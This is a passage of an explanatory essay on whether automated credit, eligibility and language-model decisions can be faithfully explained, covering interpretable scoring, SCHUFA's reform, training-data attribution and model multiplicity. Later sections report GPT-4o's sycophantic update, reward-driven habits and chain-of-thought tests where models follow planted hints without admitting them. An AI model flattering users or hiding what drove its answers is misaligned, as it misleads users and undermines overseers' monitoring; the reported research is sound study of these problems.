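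The bound is also modest for longer outputs. A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. For a 500-character chatbot answer, the theorem therefore can't require an explanation much longer than 500 characters, which anybody can read. An image contains far more data, so the theorem can require a much longer explanation for it.

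The theorem is more restrictive when an explanation has to cover everything a system does. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation must be at least about as long as the longest one for any single input. Treating a long list of questions as one input gives a stronger bound. If a system correctly answers a million questions, and each answer contains 1,000 bits that no program could derive from the questions or the other answers, the explanation must contain about a billion bits, which would take three months of nonstop reading.

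Each yes-or-no decision adds at most one bit to such a list. Forty yes-or-no facts allow about a trillion possible applicants, so an arbitrary rule for approving them could take that many bits to describe. But a rule that approved everyone with at least twenty of the facts could be stated in one sentence. Repayment also depends partly on events no file could predict, and like the coin tosses, these don't lengthen the explanation. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an accurate credit model has a short and faithful description.

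Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment either. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex in the relevant sense, citing the long history of text generators that performed poorly until large models arrived. The hypothesis seems reasonable, and it makes a short and complete explanation of a chatbot very unlikely.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that governments and companies should design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. This is sound advice about whole systems, but it would be easy to misuse. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything the network does. Suzuki and Wang also leave degrees of faithfulness to future work, so a lender can't use their result to excuse misreporting why it refused somebody.

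### Wolfram's irregular stones

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has a different reason for doubting that people will understand trained systems. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. His best-known example is Rule 30, which colours each cell in a row black or white according to the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The rule fits into eight bits, but the pattern it produces looks random, and nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting it.

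Wolfram applied the idea to training in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He took very simple systems, some of them built from rules like Rule 30, changed them at random and kept the changes that did not make them worse at a task. The systems learned, but he could not find a mechanism in them that a person might have designed. He compares training to building a wall out of irregular stones, because it uses whatever pieces of computation happen to fit. If those pieces are irreducible, there is no simpler explanation of how the result works.

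This argument concerns the number of steps in a computation. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem concerns the length of a description and sets computing time aside. Rule 30 has a short and completely faithful description that is of little use for predicting row one million. If a credit model were like that, the lender could print the whole rule in Ana's letter and she still couldn't tell, without a computer, whether paying off her debt would help.

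Wolfram gives examples but doesn't prove that training usually finds irreducible computations. His case would be weaker if people could often predict a trained network's behaviour from a short description of how it works. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for a small network that had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The network represented the numbers as sines and cosines and combined them using trigonometric identities. This is only limited evidence about larger networks, because it is one success on a simple arithmetic problem and Wolfram already expects pockets of reducibility.

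For lending, it is easier to test whether a model that people can read predicts repayment as well as the network does. If it does, the task doesn't require an irreducible computation, even if this network performs one.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks institutions should look for interpretable models before they try to explain black-box ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation which matched a model in every case would itself be a model, so the institution could discard the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

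Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and which can draw on more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. The list predicted an arrest within two years for people with more than three prior offences, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three, and for men aged 18 to 20. Readers can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, so those who find that unacceptable know which rule to object to.

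Rudin expects readable models to exist because many different models usually predict about equally well on the same data, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Results on credit data supported this in 2018, when the scoring company FICO held a competition for explaining black-box models. Rudin's team found that the best black boxes and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and entered a readable model instead.

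More recent comparisons mostly agree, at least for data in tables. Sven Kruschel and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Additive models give each feature its own curve, which a person can look at, and add up the results. But Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat the established methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A lender with few past borrowers might therefore gain from using a network.

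Any loss of accuracy harms somebody, such as an applicant who would have repaid but whom the readable model refuses. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. That rule would at least make Ana's lender train both models and measure the difference in performance. Rudin expects that lending is not a complex environment in the sense of Suzuki and Wang's theorem, and the evidence so far supports her. That expectation looks much less plausible for open-ended conversation, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

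### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA has tried something like Rudin's approach on a national scale. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that on 17 March 2026 the agency launched a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of the previous score's roughly 250 data attributes. SCHUFA calls the reform voluntary, but Huertas thinks the CJEU's rulings had made the old approach untenable.

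For its new credit score, SCHUFA gives points for each criterion, and anyone can add them up to get a total between 100 and 999. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* lists payment defaults, the age of the oldest credit card, recent instalment loans and whether the person has a mortgage among the criteria. Companies that use the new score see the same number as the person it describes.

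The agency also publishes how many points each answer earns. For the age of a person's current address, SCHUFA gives nothing for the first seven months and 6 points after that, rising to 63 after ten years, 75 after fifteen and 94 after twenty. A woman who moves after twenty years can work out that she will lose 94 points. She could not have calculated this under the old score, or learned it reliably from a LIME or SHAP chart.

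Making the model readable also changed the results. Huertas reports SCHUFA's estimate that 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. If those shares hold for all 68 million people on its files, more than five million moved down. Some of the changes were deliberate. SCHUFA says it cut the weight of credit inquiries from 40% in its old score for banks to about 20%, and now counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. So the new score is a different model rather than a translation of the old one. SCHUFA says tests by its customers confirmed the new score's accuracy, but an independent comparison would be better evidence for Rudin's case.

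The published points show how SCHUFA reached a total, but they don't justify it. SCHUFA says it uses the address criterion because people who have lived somewhere for a short time are statistically more likely to run into payment difficulties. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, includes a complaint from one person who asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and couldn't see why he had only 695 points. vzbv selected striking cases from advice centres between March and May 2026, so the report can't show how common such complaints are.

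The criteria may also disadvantage young people. SCHUFA gives the full 69 points for a person's oldest bank contract only after 20 years, and nobody aged 22 has had an overdraft or a credit card for that long. Yet SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name play no part in the score, according to Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide. A 22-year-old complained to a consumer advice centre about this kind of disadvantage, and he could make the argument because SCHUFA had published the criterion.

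Readability also helps people find errors, though not necessarily fix them. One man told an advice centre that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address. SCHUFA offered to correct the entry only if he produced a registration certificate, which he would have had to pay for. Other criteria are partly or wholly outside people's control. People cannot make a bank contract older, and SCHUFA acknowledges that each company decides for itself whether to make the inquiries that lower a customer's score.

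For now, many people could study their new SCHUFA score and still be turned down because of an old one. Huertas reports that by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies using SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched to the new one, and that the old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

### One true reason may not be enough

An explanation can be short and true and still mislead, even when people wrote the rules and anyone can read them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough to exclude it under the federal rules. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules and the application. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family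 brought its assets below the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

This happens because the refusal has two sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision regardless of the other facts. To get a different decision, a person has to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact still guarantees a refusal. Naming one complete reason therefore tells the person enough to get a different decision only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

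| | Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Changes that would reverse it | Is naming one complete reason enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | High debt together with a short history | Either fact | Yes |
| Ben | Any two of his three missing facts | Any two of them | Yes |
| The family | Assets above the limit; ownership of a home | Both facts | No |

Any two of Ben's three sufficient reasons overlap, so if the lender tells him about his income and his debt, he can fix both and get the loan, even though the lender never mentioned his credit history. The family's two reasons have nothing in common, so if the agency names only one and they fix it, the other still excludes them.

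Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. The study tested this on seven rule systems, four that control access to documents, code or computing resources and three that decide eligibility for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, citing just one of them was almost never enough for a recourse-valid explanation. The exception was a system whose reasons share a fact, as Ben's do.

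Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. On a sample of 200 explanations, the results matched a human reader's judgment 95% of the time.

In cases with several reasons, the models named a true reason 74% to 97% of the time, but gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 99% of the time. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had the highest rates of recourse-valid explanations, at 92% or more, but averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more reasons. Models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, which an agency could run cheaply on its own computers, gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time.

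Checking whether an explanation is true does not show whether acting on it would work. Arunkumar V measured how well various checks separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In cases with several reasons, checking whether an explanation named a true reason scored 0.49. GPT-6 Luna, as a judge, scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct and 0.97 when asked whether acting on them would work. This suggests that anyone auditing refusal letters should ask the second question, although one of the other two judges scored only 0.67 on it.

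The wording of the request also matters. Asking three of the smaller models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for 14 open models. The three smaller models did better still, averaging 95%, when a program worked out all the reasons from the rules and put them into the prompt. An agency that owns the rules can do this easily.

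Even these rates overstate how much the explanations would help people, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, including a change it never suggests. When three small models proposed specific changes, those changes reversed the decision in only 17% to 21% of cases.

The study gave every combination of facts the same chance of selection, so it can't show how many real applicants are refused for several reasons at once. In 86% of the public-housing refusals with several reasons, no advice could have helped, because facts the applicant could not reasonably be told to change were enough for a refusal. An honest letter would tell the applicant this, but Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models did so.

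SCHUFA's points are easier to act on than a list of reasons, since a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. But Huertas reports that SCHUFA calculates no score at all for someone with an unresolved payment default, so extra points elsewhere would not help.

Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or say that more than one applies. This suits the housing rules, where a few facts each exclude an applicant independently. It would not suit a lender that approved people with at least 20 of 40 facts. An applicant with none of them would have about 131 billion sufficient reasons for her refusal, because any set of 21 missing facts would be enough. The lender could instead tell her in one sentence that she had none of the facts and needed 20. If the lender's network followed no rule that anybody could state, the lender would have to search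 for changes that would get her approved and tell her about those.

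## Can a decision be traced back to how the system was trained?

Ana's lender can find out that her short credit history made the difference and tell her so. She may still wonder why the system counts a short history against anyone. Nobody wrote that rule, so the explanation has to come from training, which depended on the records of past borrowers, the developers' choices and some chance.

### What one past borrower contributed

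Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples contributed to an output. Its starting point is the influence of a single example, which is how the output would change if developers removed that example and retrained the system. This applies the but-for test to training records instead of facts about the applicant.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender scored Ana by looking up 100 past borrowers who also had exactly one of the three facts. Of these, 27 repaid, so her score is 0.27. Removing one borrower who repaid would lower it to 26/99, or 0.2626, while removing one of the 73 who defaulted would raise it to 27/99, or 0.2727. The lender would have to remove 47 defaulters before Ana's score passed 0.5, so removing any single record would not have changed the decision. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each defaulter has a degree of responsibility of 1/47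 for her refusal.

Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too long. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result from the model that already exists. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, build on, removing a training example z changes Ana's score f by roughly

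(1/n) ∇f(Ana)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and L(z) is the model's error on z. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. ∇L(z) therefore describes how the error on z changes with the parameters. H, the curvature of the average error, describes how sharply that average rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Together, these terms give an estimate of how far the parameters would move if z were left out of training, and ∇f(Ana) converts that movement into a change in her score.

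In the lookup example, the score itself is the only parameter. If L is half the squared error, H is 1 and a borrower who repaid has a gradient of 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. The formula estimates that removing this borrower changes the score by −0.0073, and the true change is −0.0074. The formula is less accurate for large groups. Adding up the estimates for 47 defaulters gives Ana a score of 0.40, which would still mean a refusal, whereas retraining without them gives 0.51.

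The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training ended at a point where the error rises in every direction, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that this is usually false for networks. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it so large that programs have to use rough approximations of it.

### How good are the estimates?

Researchers test an attribution method by retraining a model on many random subsets of its data and checking whether the method ranked the resulting outputs correctly. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Two influence-function methods, EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.26 and 0.18. A method that follows the training run in a few coarse segments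 scored 0.39, and MAGIC, which works backwards through every training step, scored 0.98.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) had already reported a correlation of 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, in a test that removed a random 1% of its training examples. Older methods in the same comparison did no better than guessing. This suggests that the older methods' approximations are at fault, rather than the idea of influence. But the method has to go back through the whole training run for each output it explains, and both tests covered only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows a language model's initial training on a huge body of text.

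The effect of removing a single example is harder to predict. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of leaving one example out of one training step. The correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, and were higher when each training step was smaller. These estimates used a formula matched to the optimisation procedure that developers actually use. With the usual formula, which assumes a simpler procedure, the Llama correlations were 0.16 to 0.33. Measuring the actual effects also takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs to find the separate effects of removing 50 examples, because chance variation made it necessary to repeat each run with 50 random seeds.

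Another kind of test checks whether a method can find the documents from which a model learned a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that only the documents they supplied could be the source. When one document stated each fact, the method TRAK found it about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues then changed how the methods measure error and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, so at least some of the failure is fixable.

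Sindlinger and colleagues tested initial training instead. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences, and kept the cases where only the model trained with them learned the pattern or fact. Up to 86% of the sentences that the methods ranked among the ten most influential contained the target for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% did for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of a fact, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may have helped the model guess "Paris", so ranking them highly isn't necessarily a mistake, but they would be poor evidence against whoever wrote them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unwarranted blame".

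*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies of large language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

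Ana's lender can avoid most of these problems because retraining a credit model usually takes little computing power. If the lender suspects that the model penalizes short credit histories because of records from a recession, it can retrain the model without those records and see whether Ana gets her loan. She would learn more from that result than from a list of other borrowers whose defaults each lowered her score by a fraction of a point.

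### When another run would have approved her

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order in which it processes the records. A number called the random seed determines these choices. The lender's old formula didn't depend on the seed, because a logistic regression normally has a single best fit to a given dataset. A network can end up with different parameters each time it is trained, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no attribution method can trace the resulting differences to the data.

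Chance in training can affect a model's outputs more than the choice of training data does. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance in outputs from retraining on the same data with the variance from training on different random subsets. For an image classifier, chance contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For two language tasks, it contributed 0.19 and 0.39 times as much.

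Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Suppose the lender trains a network three times on many more features, changing only the random seed, and tests each version on ten people it already knows either repaid or defaulted. One of them is Ana, who borrowed elsewhere and repaid.

| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Conflict ratio |
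|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Right (approves) | Right (approves) | Wrong (refuses) | 1/3 |
| Dora | Right | Wrong | Right | 1/3 |
| Emil | Wrong | Right | Right | 1/3 |
| Seven others | Right | Right | Right | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | |

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority about a given person. It runs from 0 to 0.5. Any two of the lender's models agree on eight people out of ten, but the decision for three people in ten depends on which model the lender deploys.

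Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found a similar pattern when they studied a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether people will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a given person 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people, at least two of the 78 models disagreed. Adding more models could raise that share but not lower it.

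Gomez, Machado and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) that changing the random seed could change the decision on about 30% of texts. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports training 1,000 models on German credit data with different seeds. Only six passed a strict selection, and the decisions for many of the 200 people in the test set still depended on which of the six a lender picked.

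Such figures depend on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, and a lender could fairly object that a model that much worse is not a real alternative. Testing only different random seeds, on the other hand, can understate the conflict between models. In an artificial dataset where half the cases were toss-ups, training 10,000 models on the same records missed much of the conflict, while training 200 models on resampled records revealed most of it.

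### Is it arbitrary?

If the lender deploys Model 3, its letter to Ana can still be faithful, because her debt may be exactly what made Model 3 refuse her. The seed is also a but-for cause of the refusal, so a fuller explanation would add that the lender happened to train a model that was wrong about her.

Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides cases by flipping coins. The comparison goes a little too far, because Model 3, unlike a coin, always treats identical applicants alike. Language models sometimes treat them differently. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies decisions that vary with random noise, the order of the options or a harmless rewording, even when the model stays fixed. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry less about one consistent model than about the same people losing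 out arbitrarily across many decisions. If every lender bought Model 3, Ana would be refused everywhere because of a single draw.

It also matters who gets the conflicting predictions. In the Catalan data, they were mostly people close to the threshold, about whom the evidence was weak anyway. Wherever a lender draws the line, some people will fall just below it. The disagreement that Gomez and colleagues found is harder to excuse, since their models disagreed even about texts on which human readers were unanimous. A refusal seems troublingly arbitrary when the lender could easily have discovered the conflict but didn't look. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and treat conflict between equally well-supported models as a ground for reversing the decision.

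A lender that does look can take a majority vote among its models. In the table, this gives the right answer for all ten people, but only because no two models make the same mistake. Singh and Castillo found that their models' errors largely overlapped, so voting can correct fewer of them. Voting also makes the system harder to explain, since the lender has to account for many models at once.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that deployers calculate the conflict ratio for each person and have a human examine the cases where it is high. They argue that this fits the AI Act, which asks providers to document accuracy for "specific persons". Referring these cases to a human openly acknowledges that the models can't settle them, though the reviewer may have no better evidence than the models used. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research has largely not tested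 whether arbitrary differences between models carry over into the decisions people make with them.

Another option is to openly pick a model at random for each person. This would at least keep one unlucky draw from affecting Ana at every lender. But Singh and Castillo, who report that the people involved often dislike random decisions, prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces. Compared with their typical single model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this trade-off on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. The argument doesn't apply well to lending, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too, and because a lender that approves anyone whom any of its models approves becomes more lenient with every model it trains.

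### Flattery and goblins

Developers of language models ask a broader version of Ana's question when a model shows a behavior nobody intended. They usually look first at the stages of training rather than at individual examples.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal,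 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The timing makes it fairly clear that the update caused the change, but the explanation of which part of the update was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. OpenAI's account gives more information about the review before release. The standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

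A second investigation, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), got further. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the versions with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

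This explained the habit in Nerdy conversations but not elsewhere, so the investigators tracked it during training. It grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. They also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which suggests a loop where one model's rewarded outputs become training material for the next. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

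OpenAI thus directly measured what the reward favored, whereas in the sycophancy case it had mostly inferred this. Only parallel trends suggest that the habit spread to other conversations, and OpenAI again did not report retraining the model without the suspect reward. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is weak evidence about training, because that change also removed the instructions that had encouraged playful language. Both investigations explain a tendency across millions of answers, but neither could show that the reward caused the behavior in a particular answer.

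### What developers would have to keep

OpenAI could investigate the goblins because it still had outputs from training and could see how each reward had scored them. Outsiders had neither, so they can't check its conclusions. Different questions about training call for different records:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Would the decision change without certain training examples? | The exact training data, the code, the settings and the random seed |
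| How did an example act during training? | The order of the data, the size of each training step, the optimiser's settings and saved copies of the model along the way |
| Would an equally good model have decided differently? | The alternative models and their test results, or the means to train them again |
| Which reward encouraged a habit? | Outputs from each stage of training, with the score that each reward gave them |
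| Did the habit come from an earlier model? | A label on all training data that a model wrote |

Deng and colleagues' method replays the recorded training log, so it can't work if the developer threw the log away. Even a complete log doesn't guarantee an identical rerun, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, but Deng and colleagues found this error relatively small. Getting the copies of the model saved during training is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders get only the final version of models such as Llama and Qwen, as Quirke and colleagues point out. A company that fine-tunes one of these models can trace what its own training added, but not what the model had already learned.

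For Ana's lender, the first and third rows might mean one archived dataset, a few files of code and an afternoon of computing. If the lender bought the model instead of building it, it would need the builder to keep these records and hand them over. The lender also has to keep Ana's file as it stood on the day of the refusal, because without it nobody can tell whether a retrained model would have treated her differently. Developers can't recreate most of this material after a complaint arrives, whether or not the law requires anyone to keep it.

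## Can it be found out why a language model did what it did?

Suppose Ana's lender now gives her whole application to a language model, including her bank statements and her letter about her debts. The model writes a page of reasoning, recommends a refusal and drafts a letter telling her why. She gets far more to read than she did with a credit score, but somebody still has to find out whether the explanation reflects why the model recommended a refusal.

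The methods that worked for the lender's network are hard to apply to a language model. A program could try all eight combinations of Ana's three facts, but nobody can list every way to change a letter. A language model also writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random using those probabilities. The same application might lead to a refusal in seven runs out of ten, so any one refusal depends on the random draws as well as the application. If the model works as an agent, meaning it also takes actions such as searching records or sending emails, the result of each action becomes part of what it reads next, and a decision may come after a hundred steps.

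### Planting a hint

Most current models write a chain of thought, a text of reasoning, before they answer. If that text matched what produced the answer, the lender could simply read it. Researchers test this by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
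3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Because the researcher added the hint, they know one thing that changed the answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary response.

The best-known version of the test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who devised the six kinds of hint that Young used. As Young reports, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning could make models exploit hints more often, but they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

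Young ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. It depended more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer key that someone had obtained without authorisation, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

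DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8% in Young's tests, almost twice its 2025 rate, but this is poor evidence of improvement. Young's hints were more blatant, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and the judge that read the reasoning used a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement.

That last difference can be large. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same 10,276 cases to three classifiers. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful, the same search backed by a panel of three language models counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first with the panel and seventh with Claude. Suppose the reasoning mentions that a professor favours B, then works through a page of chemistry and arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude might well not,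 because it had to judge whether the text presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. For hints about a professor, there were 883 cases that only the panel counted as faithful and 2 that only Claude did. Claude's criterion is closer to what Ana needs, because a letter can mention her debt in passing without giving it as the reason for the decision.

Ana would also see the final letter but not the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched models' reasoning and answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, although 93% of its reasoning did. An auditor who reads only refusal letters would therefore miss a lot that the reasoning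 reveals.

The test has its own weaknesses. Young ran each version of a question once, so a model whose answers vary between runs could have given the hinted one by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive for this reason. A model that reports following a planted hint may still have left out other influences that nobody planted. And models that follow hints less often produce fewer cases to study.

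For the newest closed models, outsiders mostly depend on what developers disclose. Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that none of the three leading American developers reports a comprehensive set of tests for whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Tests that give the model a hint mainly detect reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached. A model may also need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer even though the words don't describe the computation, and researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops. Or the model may carry information in its choice of words, and paraphrasing the text should stop this from working.

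The disclosures so far are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon similarly but found its reasoning still legible. They also report that Anthropic's audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

### When self-explanations help

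An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions, mostly of people or patients, and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each description they found another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Other language models then predicted the answer for the second description, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

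(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 1/3, because it removes a third of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped, scoring between 11% and 37%. Random sampling accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%.

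Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. On the income questions, though, explanations were more misleading when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is better evidence that the models had trouble describing complicated judgements than that they were concealing bias.

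Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with a different model's explanation for the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, so models may have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two models on identical data to predict how one of them would respond to changes in a prompt. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. They also found that, for odd responses to open-ended prompts, explanations from models without special training didn't help predictors at all.

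Ana's file is mostly a table of facts, like the data Mayne and colleagues used, so her lender can reasonably treat the model's explanation as a lead. If the draft letter gives her debt as the reason, the lender should change the debt figure and rerun the application several times before sending the letter.

### Reading the activations

Other tools bypass the model's own account and read its activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output.

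An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can label, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum while others computed its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1. The graph showed that the model had not used this method, although the method is correct. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

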